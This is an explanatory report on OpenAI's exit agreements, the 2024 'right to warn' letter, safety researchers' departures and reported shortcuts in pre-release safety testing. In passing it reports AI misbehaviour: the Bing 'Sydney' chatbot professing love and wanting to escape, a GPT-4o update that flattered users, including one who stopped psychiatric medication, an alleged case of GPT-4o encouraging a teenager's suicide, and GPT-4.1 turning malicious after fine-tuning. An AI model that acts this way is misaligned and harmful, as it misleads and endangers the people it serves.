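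If they are right, OpenAI's agreements did less harm, but silence was never very reassuring. For example, if 80 of 100 departing employees with concerns would have kept quiet without an agreement, silence would lower the estimate only to about 46 percent.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* focused mainly on former employees who had gone on to evaluate or regulate AI. Hilton answered that such jobs rarely involve publicly criticising a company, and that the post overstated the contract's scope by describing it as a ban on anything that might make OpenAI less valuable. He was probably right about the contract, but an evaluator who has secretly promised not to criticise a company has a conflict of interest that others cannot take into account.

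Piper thought that the exception for mutual agreements covered Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic. If it did cover Anthropic's leaders, the friendly words on both sides when Dario Amodei's group left OpenAI in 2020 are weaker evidence of a friendly split than they seemed. Amodei later attacked OpenAI's leadership, so any promise he made did not silence him permanently.

### The right to warn

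On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI. Former employees Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler signed by name, while four current and two other former employees signed anonymously. The other two signatories were Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Ramana Kumar, who used to work there. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

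The signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account while governments did not oversee them effectively. Laws that protect whistleblowers mostly concern illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity
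- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

OpenAI had already partly met the first of these requests by releasing its former staff. It had also announced an anonymous hotline in March, but the signatories wanted a channel that reached people outside the company. The last request was the most demanding because it would let employees decide for themselves that the other channels had failed and then publish company secrets. The signatories accepted that employees should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed.

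The letter's signatories did not describe any particular dangerous incident at OpenAI, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sceptical of the group. The lack of detail limits the letter's value as evidence about OpenAI's safety, though people still under confidentiality agreements could hardly have supplied more. Kokotajlo, who had kept his freedom to speak, told the *New York Times* that OpenAI was "recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI.

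### The complaint to the SEC

In a letter dated July 1, 2024, a lawyer for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to investigate the agreements. American law forbids companies, including private ones, to obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations to the SEC. According to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024), the lawyer, Stephen Kohn, alleged four violations: OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, had to keep the agreements secret, and had to give up payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

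Kohn argued that safe AGI could not be built in secret. He wanted the SEC to make OpenAI tell all current and past employees that the improper terms were void, and he asked for fines even if the company had since corrected the terms.

The 2024 exit papers support only part of this complaint. OpenAI said in them that nothing in the release prevented departing employees from giving information to a state or federal agency. This weakens the allegation about consent, at least for that document, although Kohn's complaint also covered other employment contracts. But departing employees did give up any money they might recover through a government case, and the secrecy clause was as broad as he alleged. A worried employee without a lawyer might also have noticed the threats more than the exceptions.

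OpenAI told the Associated Press that its policies protected employees' rights to make legally protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC did not say whether it would investigate. Senator Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had long campaigned against such agreements, wrote to Altman on August 1 (Grassley, 2024). He asked for the revised contracts, the number of times since 2023 that employees had asked to give information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations.

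After the new exit papers, it was still unclear how freely current staff could speak. In October 2026, three fired employees said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged on LessWrong that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements, which offer departing staff money in return for certain promises, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had since recognised the problem and would not enforce the agreements against anyone who raised concerns about safety at the company. He added that it had never tied them to vested equity. Anyone who had signed one was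 now free to say so, he said, and he regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point".

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told McCandlish that this last remark seemed to be "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he had seen clearly forbade signers to mention the non-disparagement clause. McCandlish replied that Anthropic was claiming only that everyone who had signed a confidential agreement could now say so, not that it had never offered one. He invited anyone with concerns about their agreement to email Anthropic, and said the company would continue to honour its own obligations under mutual agreements.

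OpenAI's practice was much more coercive. It threatened people with the loss of equity they had already earned, while a person who rejected Anthropic's severance terms gave up an extra payment. But Anthropic's secrecy also kept outsiders from knowing which of its former employees had promised to keep quiet.

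## Why safety researchers left in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI lost at least seven people who worked on AGI safety in the six months or so before it began releasing former employees from their exit agreements in late May 2024. More left that summer and autumn. Many of them could now explain why. Some no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders, and others wanted to publish more freely or to work on things the company had stopped supporting. One of the most senior said he had no complaint about OpenAI's support for alignment research.

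### Who left and what they said

The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*, a summary of Vox's reporting, named the first seven. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the Superalignment team, and William Saunders, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov did technical research under them. Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe were on the AI governance team, according to Lawfare. The table adds six well-known departures from later in 2024.

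| Name | Left | Work at OpenAI | Reason given in public | Went on to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | February 2024 | Superalignment | None at first; later, lost faith in OpenAI's decisions about AGI | Public advocacy |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | April 2024 | Superalignment | OpenAI dismissed him over an alleged leak | Essays on AGI, then an investment fund |
| Pavel Izmailov | April 2024 | Superalignment | OpenAI dismissed him over an alleged leak | New York University |
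| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Governance | Lost trust in the leadership | A forecasting nonprofit |
| Cullen O'Keefe | April 2024 | Governance and law | A new job | Institute for Law & AI |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | Chief scientist | A project that mattered to him personally | His own company, Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Head of alignment | Disagreed about priorities; lacked compute | Anthropic |
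| John Schulman | August 2024 | Co-founder; took over alignment from Leike | Wanted hands-on alignment research | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab |
| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | Freedom to publish; independence | AI policy nonprofit |
| Richard Ngo | November 2024 | Governance | Found it harder to trust that his work would do good | Independent research |
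| Lilian Weng | November 2024 | Vice president for research and safety | Wanted something new after seven years | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Steven Adler | November 2024 | Tests for dangerous abilities; AGI readiness | Alarm at the pace of AI development | Independent writing |
| Rosie Campbell | November 2024 | AGI readiness | Saw no place left for her kind of work | A nonprofit that studies AI welfare |

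Schulman's departure is hard to categorize. OpenAI put him in charge of alignment when Leike resigned, and he left for Anthropic less than three months later. He said that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research and that he was not leaving for lack of support, though the timing makes it look as if he, like Leike, had lost confidence in the company. He stayed at Anthropic for only about six months, so he may have been looking for the right job.

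The departures of late 2024 are easier to connect. Ngo told colleagues that he was following Brundage, who had left three weeks earlier, Data Center Dynamics reported. Campbell worked closely with Brundage and resigned soon after OpenAI broke up his team. Adler left in the same month but announced it only in January 2025, when he wrote on X that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. He added that no laboratory had solved alignment, so he was criticising the whole industry at least as much as his former employer. (Such departures continued. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in October 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.)

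### The two dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Within weeks, Fortune (2024) cited Aschenbrenner's case in an article about whether the company's safety team was "gradually being hollowed out". DailyAI's *OpenAI's superalignment meltdown* noted that OpenAI had provided no evidence of wrongdoing, and reported speculation by insiders that the company had targeted the two men because they were allies of Sutskever. This is conceivable, since the dismissals came five months after Sutskever voted to remove Altman, but nobody has produced evidence for it.

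In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security. He said he had removed what he thought was sensitive before sharing it with three outside researchers for feedback. He also said he had earlier angered managers by sending directors a memo that criticised OpenAI's protection against theft by foreign governments. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised led to his dismissal.

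These accounts could both be true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule that his managers would have overlooked if he had annoyed them less. Outsiders can't judge how serious the breach was because they haven't seen the document, and much less is public about Izmailov's case. Neither dismissal is evidence that a researcher had lost faith in OpenAI. But the dismissals shrank the Superalignment team and probably made its remaining members more careful about asking outsiders for comments.

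### Kokotajlo's count

In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI were left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) described this as a loss of nearly half.

His category included only people researching how to keep future, much more capable systems under control. It excluded staff who stopped current models from writing malware or explaining how to make weapons. He also seems to have counted how many of an original group remained, which would leave new recruits out of the figure. He had left in April but still had friends working on AGI safety at OpenAI.

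Kokotajlo's figures imply 14 departures, and two checks support that number. Goldman named eight people who had left after Sutskever and Leike: Schulman, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Adding the seven who had left by May gives 15. The Superalignment team's best-known paper, published in December 2023, had twelve authors, seven of whom had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024.

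The starting figure of 30 is less certain because it depends on who counts as an AGI safety researcher. Schulman had spent much of his time on training methods for OpenAI's products, and O'Keefe worked on law and policy. If the group had 40 members, 14 departures would be 35 percent.

A month later, Fortune (2024) broadened the estimate by attributing to Kokotajlo the claim that "half the company's AI safety staff" had left, when his statement was about a small group of specialists.

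OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and that rigorous debate about risks was crucial. It did not dispute the number in the remarks she quoted. Some prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought worries about AGI were overhyped, so on their view the losses mattered little. But Goldman pointed out that AGI safety researchers had developed some of the most effective ways of controlling the models people already used.

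### Turnover, offers and computing power

If these were ordinary departures from a fast-growing company, safety researchers should have left at about the same rate as other employees. Many other people did leave. By September 2024 only three of OpenAI's 11 founders remained, one of them on sabbatical, and Mira Murati and the research chief Bob McGrew resigned that month. Suchir Balaji, a researcher who did not work on safety, had left in August after almost four years and publicly objected to how the company used copyrighted work. Employees had also recently been able to sell equity in the tender offer, and people with savings find it easier to quit.

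OpenAI hasn't published its overall turnover, so outsiders can't properly compare it with turnover among safety researchers. Still, Kokotajlo's figures imply a very high rate. Losing 14 of 30 members in eight months amounts to losing about 61 percent in a year if the pace continues. At an annual turnover of 20 percent, a group of 30 would have lost about four people in the same eight months. Even allowing for a large error in the estimate, ordinary turnover can account for only part of the loss.

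Some departures outside the safety teams may have had similar causes. OpenAI's head of nonprofit and strategic initiatives and its head of social impact both left in the spring of 2024. Their jobs were closer to the charitable mission than to the products.

Better offers explain more of the departures, at least among technical researchers. Leike, Schulman, Burns and Kirchner all joined Anthropic. Weng, and later Schulman, went to Thinking Machines Lab, which Murati had founded. But a move to Anthropic is consistent with several explanations. A researcher might have gone there because they distrusted Altman, or only because they wanted more computing power for alignment.

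Departures among governance staff are more informative, because most of those who left did not join competitors. Kokotajlo, O'Keefe, Brundage, Ngo and Campbell went to nonprofits or worked for themselves, so a rival's pay does not explain why they left. Kokotajlo had also been prepared to lose equity worth most of what his family owned.

People who wrote about law and policy were leaving at much the same time as those who ran experiments, which is also a problem for the theory that safety researchers left because they lacked resources. A shortage of chips should drive out people who need them for experiments, and Leike did complain about compute when he resigned. But it should have had little effect on people who worked on law and policy.

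### Lost trust and the board crisis

Distrust of OpenAI's leaders could explain departures from both groups. If it does, we would also expect people to criticise those leaders more openly once they were free to, and some did. Saunders resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when another LessWrong user asked him why. That summer he compared OpenAI to the builders of the *Titanic*, and in September he told a Senate subcommittee that he had lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. Kokotajlo told Vox that he had joined with "substantial hope" that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, but that it "slowly became clear to many of us that this would not happen".

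The failed attempt to dismiss Altman sped up this loss of trust but did not start it. Kokotajlo was already thinking of leaving before November 2023. He told Goldman that it "sort of sealed the deal" when the directors who cared most about AGI safety lost their seats. He felt that Altman and Greg Brockman had been "consolidating power" since then, although he acknowledged he could not see what was happening behind the scenes. Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI since 2021, wrote in his farewell message that he had "a lot of unanswered questions about the events of the last twelve months", according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. These questions had made it harder for him to trust that his work would benefit the world, but he also wrote that there was "no single main driver" of his decision to leave.

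Ngo later told the physicist and podcast host Stephen Hsu that Altman had "a very earnest mode" and "a Machiavellian mode", and was good at both. This might explain why people who worked with Altman formed such different impressions of him.

A more charitable explanation is that OpenAI's leaders simply disagreed with the researchers. The Decoder suggested in May 2024 that management might have changed its mind about how soon AGI was feasible, or felt pressure from competitors to put speed first. Altman had recently said that making existing systems larger would not be enough. Two years later he told the *New Yorker* that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety, Tech Brew reported. He may have been sincere. But OpenAI had recruited these people partly by telling them that it took the traditional concerns seriously, so even an honest change of mind would have given them a reason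 to stop relying on what it told them.

The distrust was not universal. Schulman and Brundage left after OpenAI dropped its exit agreements, but neither spoke about Altman as Saunders had. This suggests that the agreements had not simply been hiding a shared opinion of Altman.

### Publishing and independence

Brundage gave the fullest explanation of any departing employee in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He had worked at OpenAI for more than six years and called advising its executives and board "essentially my dream job". He wrote that he no longer had time for research he thought important. He also could not write about everything he wanted to, because OpenAI had become so prominent and so many people reviewed what it published. He thought some limits were reasonable for a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, "but for me the constraints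 have become too much".

Brundage also wanted to be less biased. He wrote that it was difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working there every day, and that people were right to be suspicious of policy ideas that came from the industry. His last reason was that he had already told the executives and directors what he thought OpenAI needed to do to prepare for AGI.

He still recommended working at OpenAI to most people who could, especially on safety and security, and said recent additions to the board were a step in the right direction. His later writing about the company was harsher.

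Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Fortune (2024) connected Brundage's complaint with Altman's anger at Helen Toner over her paper the year before. Toner's case is different because she was an OpenAI board member writing for a university, but it suggests that Altman cared about what people close to OpenAI published.

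The problem continued after Brundage's departure. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher at OpenAI, left in September 2025 and reportedly told colleagues that his group was under pressure to advocate for the company as well as to do rigorous research.

Complaints about limits on publishing came mainly from the policy side, as expected, since such limits should bother people who write for the public more than engineers who train models. The explanations therefore mostly apply to different people. The Superalignment researchers had reason to complain about compute and could do the same work elsewhere, while the governance researchers wanted to speak and publish. Loss of trust appears in both groups and best explains the resignations of Kokotajlo and Saunders. It only partly explains Ngo's resignation and does little to explain Schulman's.

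### Campbell's testimony

In May 2026, Rosie Campbell testified as a witness for Elon Musk that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products while she worked there. She had joined in 2021 to help set up safety rules for developers who built on its models, and later worked on AGI readiness. One of that team's main concerns was that a few companies might come to control most of the world's AI capability.

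When OpenAI broke up the team in late 2024, it offered the members a chance to find other jobs in the company. Campbell looked and did not see one that would let her do the work she cared about. She told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission if nobody did such work, according to The Mendocino Voice. (The newspaper's account has OpenAI disbanding the Superalignment team at the same time, but that had happened in May.)

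Musk's lawyers called Campbell because her story helped their case, but she had told much the same story before the trial. In her farewell message to colleagues, she wrote that some of the changes of the previous year had unsettled her, as had the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture. She also thanked OpenAI for supporting "slightly weird" policy research. The change she described is not really in dispute. Platformer had written in 2024 that OpenAI "placed a premium on speed" after ChatGPT, courted developers and reached a valuation of $90 billion in less than a year.

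It is harder to say whether the shift to products betrayed the mission. OpenAI's lawyer pressed Campbell on this, asking whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of computing power, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". This was her weakest answer, because OpenAI had created its capped-profit company largely to pay for computing, and Leike had complained that his safety researchers had too little of it. A better answer would have been that OpenAI needed the money from products but did not have to neglect long-term safety to earn it.

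She made two other statements that helped OpenAI. According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, which quotes Business Insider's report, she had supported Altman's return in 2023 because she thought it was the best way to keep the company from disintegrating into Microsoft. She also thought that Musk's company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. Neither statement contradicts her criticism. But her reason for supporting Altman's return shows that signatures on the employees' letter of 2023 are weak evidence of what the signers thought of him. Her comparison with xAI shows that OpenAI could disappoint its safety staff and still be more careful than a competitor.

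### The people who stayed

For each person in the table, several others with similar concerns stayed at OpenAI, and the public heard much less from them. Employees are bound by confidentiality agreements and answer to managers, and reporters looking into a company's problems tend to call people who have left. Kokotajlo said that some who stayed had moved to teams where they could do work similar to what they had done before. Leike evidently thought staying was worthwhile, since he ended his resignation thread by telling OpenAI's employees he was counting on them to bring about "the cultural change that's needed" (Fortune, 2024).

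Resignations alone don't show how many of OpenAI's safety staff were worried, because some worried employees stayed. Joshua Achiam was one of them. In 2018, a few months after he joined, he interrupted Musk's farewell speech to the staff to object that Musk's plan to pursue AGI at Tesla sounded reckless. Musk called him a jackass. According to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026), Dario Amodei and another colleague then gave Achiam a golden statue of a donkey's hindquarters, inscribed "never stop being a jackass for safety". Achiam stayed when Amodei left to found Anthropic and did not leave until mid-2026, after every departure in the table.

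The opinions of those who stayed are also biased. Kokotajlo thought that which views seemed reasonable at an AI company depended on majority opinion and financial incentives, so he found it unsurprising that each company concluded the world would be better off if it won the race. When the most worried people leave, the average opinion among those who remain also becomes more favourable, even if nobody changes their mind.

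A resignation is also weak evidence about the quality of a company's safety measures. In a later online discussion of why Brundage and Ngo had left, one former OpenAI employee wrote that the leadership's untrustworthiness had been a significant factor in leaving, but bad safety policies had not. If policies had been the reason, this person explained, the right thing would have been to find out what security measures OpenAI had and raise specific objections before going. The people who resigned knew their leaders far better than outsiders did, so their distrust deserves weight, but most of them were not reporting that they had inspected a particular model and found it dangerous.

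## Reported shortcuts in safety testing before release, 2023 to 2025

The more specific complaints about OpenAI's safety work concern the checks meant to come before a release, while few of the researchers who left the company complained about a particular model. At least once, Microsoft released an OpenAI model to the public without a review that the two companies had agreed on. On other occasions OpenAI ran its tests but rushed them, and in April 2025 it loosened some of its safety rules.

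### The steps before a release

OpenAI set its own standard for careful testing with GPT-4, which it spent more than six months testing and adjusting between the end of training in August 2022 and the launch in March 2023. Staff measured the model's capabilities, and outsiders helped with red-teaming, which meant trying to make the model misbehave so that OpenAI could fix its weaknesses before release. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023), specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks worked with early versions. Most outside experts had tried only the public ChatGPT, which OpenAI had already trained to refuse dangerous requests.

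OpenAI described the results in a system card published with the model. No American law required it to run the tests or release the card. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* compared OpenAI's safety efforts with a voluntary risk framework that a US standards agency had issued that January.

A powerful new model also had to go to the Deployment Safety Board, the joint body with Microsoft. Microsoft (2023) wrote in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit that the two companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. The companies' staff documented for the board the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. GPT-4 went through this review. After the joint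 review, Microsoft ran a separate safety review of its own product.

In December 2023 OpenAI introduced the Preparedness Framework, its rules for catastrophic risks. Staff would rate each model low, medium, high or critical, both without and with safeguards, in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy, meaning the ability to act and survive without human help. OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated medium or lower in every area with safeguards, and could not keep developing one that was still rated critical with them. A Safety Advisory Group would review the results and advise the company's leaders, whose decisions the board of directors could overrule. OpenAI also promised regular drills to test the process "against the pressures of our business and our own culture", according to the Lokmat Times.

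In May 2024 OpenAI said that the advisory group already reviewed models before release. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan later cited this statement in a letter to Altman. From September 2024 the board's Safety and Security Committee was responsible for overseeing the whole process, and the California Attorney General (2025) wrote that role into an agreement with the company.

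### GPT-4 in India

In late 2022 Microsoft was testing a Bing chatbot on users in India. Some of the tests used GPT-4, months before its release, and the Deployment Safety Board had not approved them. An employee told an independent OpenAI director about these tests after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning them. These details come from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*.

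Rosie Campbell brought up the episode at the 2026 trial. She said that the model itself did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026).

This is the clearest case of a broken rule, though Microsoft ran the tests. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #12* that Altman had allowed them, while Windows Central described them as a breach by Microsoft. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the risks of building a Bing chatbot on the unreleased model, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Even if Altman had no say in the tests, he could have told his directors about them.

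Microsoft was slow to admit that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India. In February 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models". In June 2024 Microsoft denied to the *New York Times* that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that some had included an early version of it without the safety board's review.

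Microsoft also missed a warning from the tests. Soon after the new Bing launched in February 2023, the chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that it wanted to escape. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appear to have encountered similar behaviour months earlier. A Microsoft executive wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

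Whether a review would have helped is less clear. Microsoft and OpenAI red-teamed the new Bing extensively before its launch, but it still behaved badly in public, and Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. Nobody is known to have come to serious harm. Mowshowitz thought the Indian tests might have had permanent effects, because the results entered the data used to train later models. Nobody has shown that they did, and the worldwide launch generated far more text about Sydney than the tests.

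### What Altman said about the safety board

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner later found that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. If so, the directors could not rely on what Altman told them about approvals, though this would not show that OpenAI released the other two enhancements without permission.

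The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, was similar. Lawyers asked Murati whether Altman had been truthful when he told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, whose account differed from Altman's (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, 2026).

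Murati also said that she made sure the model went to the safety board anyway, AI Directory reported. Musk's lawyer, however, contended at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. If Murati is right, Altman gave her false information that could have led OpenAI to skip the review, but she made sure the review happened.

Mowshowitz, writing a year before she testified, assumed the model had bypassed the board. He thought bypassing it was "not crazy" and objected only to the false statement about the lawyers. His distinction is sensible, because a company can reasonably decide that a modest update needs no second review, but the executive in charge of the release has to know who made that decision. Altman told the jury in general terms that he had not tried to deceive the board. Nobody has linked any harm to GPT-4 Turbo.

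### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, launched on May 13, 2024, was OpenAI's first major release under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI sent invitations to the launch party before the safety team had run its tests, and the team had less than a week to finish them, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the *Washington Post*, which first reported the story that July.

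A spokesperson admitted that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but said OpenAI had not cut corners. A company representative gave a more detailed defence in the Sun Journal. He said he had seen in April that time would be short, and had agreed with Murati and other leaders to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests found anything alarming. Staff did dry runs for several weeks so that they could start testing as soon as the final model arrived. They had human evaluators ready in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and told the Safety Advisory Group to expect the results.

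Weeks of preparation made the week of testing GPT-4o more useful, and the fallback plan meant that a bad result would not have forced OpenAI to cancel the launch. But the plan depended on the team noticing a bad result in time. In September 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the staff had nine days, worked 20 hours a day and could not double-check their work, and that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's August system card had rated the model's persuasiveness as borderline medium, which was still low enough for release.

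The Decoder suggested two explanations for the rush. Either OpenAI was being reckless for commercial reasons, or its managers thought the dangers of current models were exaggerated and talk of safety was mainly useful as marketing. A less damning possibility is that they took the dangers seriously but expected GPT-4o to be about as safe as GPT-4, which had similar abilities. They seem to have been right about catastrophic risks, since nobody has shown that GPT-4o helped anyone make a weapon or carry out a major cyberattack.

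The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicide and that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Even if the other allegations are true, it is uncertain whether the shortened testing contributed to his death. The Preparedness tests checked for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, and more time for them would not necessarily have revealed how the model treated a distressed teenager over several months.

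### From months to days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers had less than a week with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One of them called this "reckless" and told the newspaper, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

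The immediate worry was o3, a model trained to reason at length through hard problems, which OpenAI released that month. The company said it had saved time through efficiencies and automation, according to Keegan's *FT: Sources say OpenAI cutting corners on AI safety*. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the newly revised Preparedness Framework.

Automation can explain part of the difference. A computer can put thousands of biology questions or hacking exercises to a model overnight, and by 2025 OpenAI already had tests that it was still developing when it evaluated GPT-4. The six months spent on GPT-4 also included work to make the model safer, so not all of that time went to testing. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024 and invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access, so some version of it was available for months before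 its release.

Automated tests find only what their designers thought to look for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI often tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI replied that the versions were basically identical. That may be true of most of them, but outsiders had no way to compare them.

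Outsiders can't easily judge whether days of testing were enough for o3, and insiders apparently found it hard too. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures had been "very siloed", adding, "I could never really tell what we had promised". The leadership of the Safety Advisory Group had also changed without announcement. A spokesperson said that Sandhini Agarwal had been running it for two months. No accident or attack has been traced to the shorter tests, but that is weak evidence that they were adequate, because the tests are meant to catch rare disasters.

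### Late and missing system cards

Outsiders can judge whether testing was adequate only if the developer publishes what it found. OpenAI published GPT-4's system card at launch, but it published GPT-4o's on August 8, 2024, 87 days after releasing the model. In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes long reports, to customers who paid $200 a month. It published the system card 23 days later, when it opened the tool to cheaper subscriptions. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had finished its safety tests before the first release.

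OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a system card. The company told TechCrunch that it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", meaning that it was not among the most capable models.

OpenAI could argue that the wording of its promises did not require a safety report for GPT-4.1. In July 2023, it and six other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to publish safety reports on significant new models. The commitments covered only models more powerful than the best then available. OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models than GPT-4.1, though GPT-4.1 was better at programming than GPT-4o and could read much longer documents. Steven Adler, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, said that these reports, known as system cards, were the industry's main tool for being open about safety, and that each company decided for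 itself when to publish one.

When a model is released without a safety report, customers and researchers have to find its weaknesses themselves, though the missing report does not make the model dangerous. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, found that GPT-4.1 was more likely than GPT-4o to give malicious answers after extra training on insecure computer code. The effect did not appear in ordinary use. In May, OpenAI published a web page with safety results for its main models, including GPT-4.1, which supplied some of the missing information.

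### The update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to agree with almost anything. It praised absurd business ideas, and in one widely shared conversation it congratulated a user who had stopped taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI started rolling back the update three days later.

On May 2, OpenAI published an explanation of how its model had come to flatter users. The company had begun rewarding the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. This weakened the other training signals that had kept flattery in check. The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and relied on the good results. It called this "the wrong call"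 and promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch.

The people who looked at the model by hand noticed something that the automated tests had missed, and OpenAI overruled them. That counts against the company's claim, made two weeks earlier, that automation could safely replace much of the time once spent on testing. However, OpenAI broke no rule, and nobody has suggested that a longer round of the same tests would have caught the problem. It also found the fault once the model was in use and corrected it within days, which is how its policy of iterative deployment is meant to work, and then published an unusually frank explanation.

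The harm is hard to measure. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each week, and a few days of bad advice may have hurt some of them. But GPT-4o was prone to flattery both before and after this update, so it would be difficult to attribute any one person's decision to the update.

### The revised Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a new version of the framework on April 15, 2025, the day after it released GPT-4.1. The table compares the main rules.

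| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with formal limits | Cyberattacks; biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI that improves itself |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
| Condition for release | Medium or lower once safeguards are in place | A "high" model needs safeguards that make severe harm sufficiently unlikely |
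| If a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards | No such clause | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |

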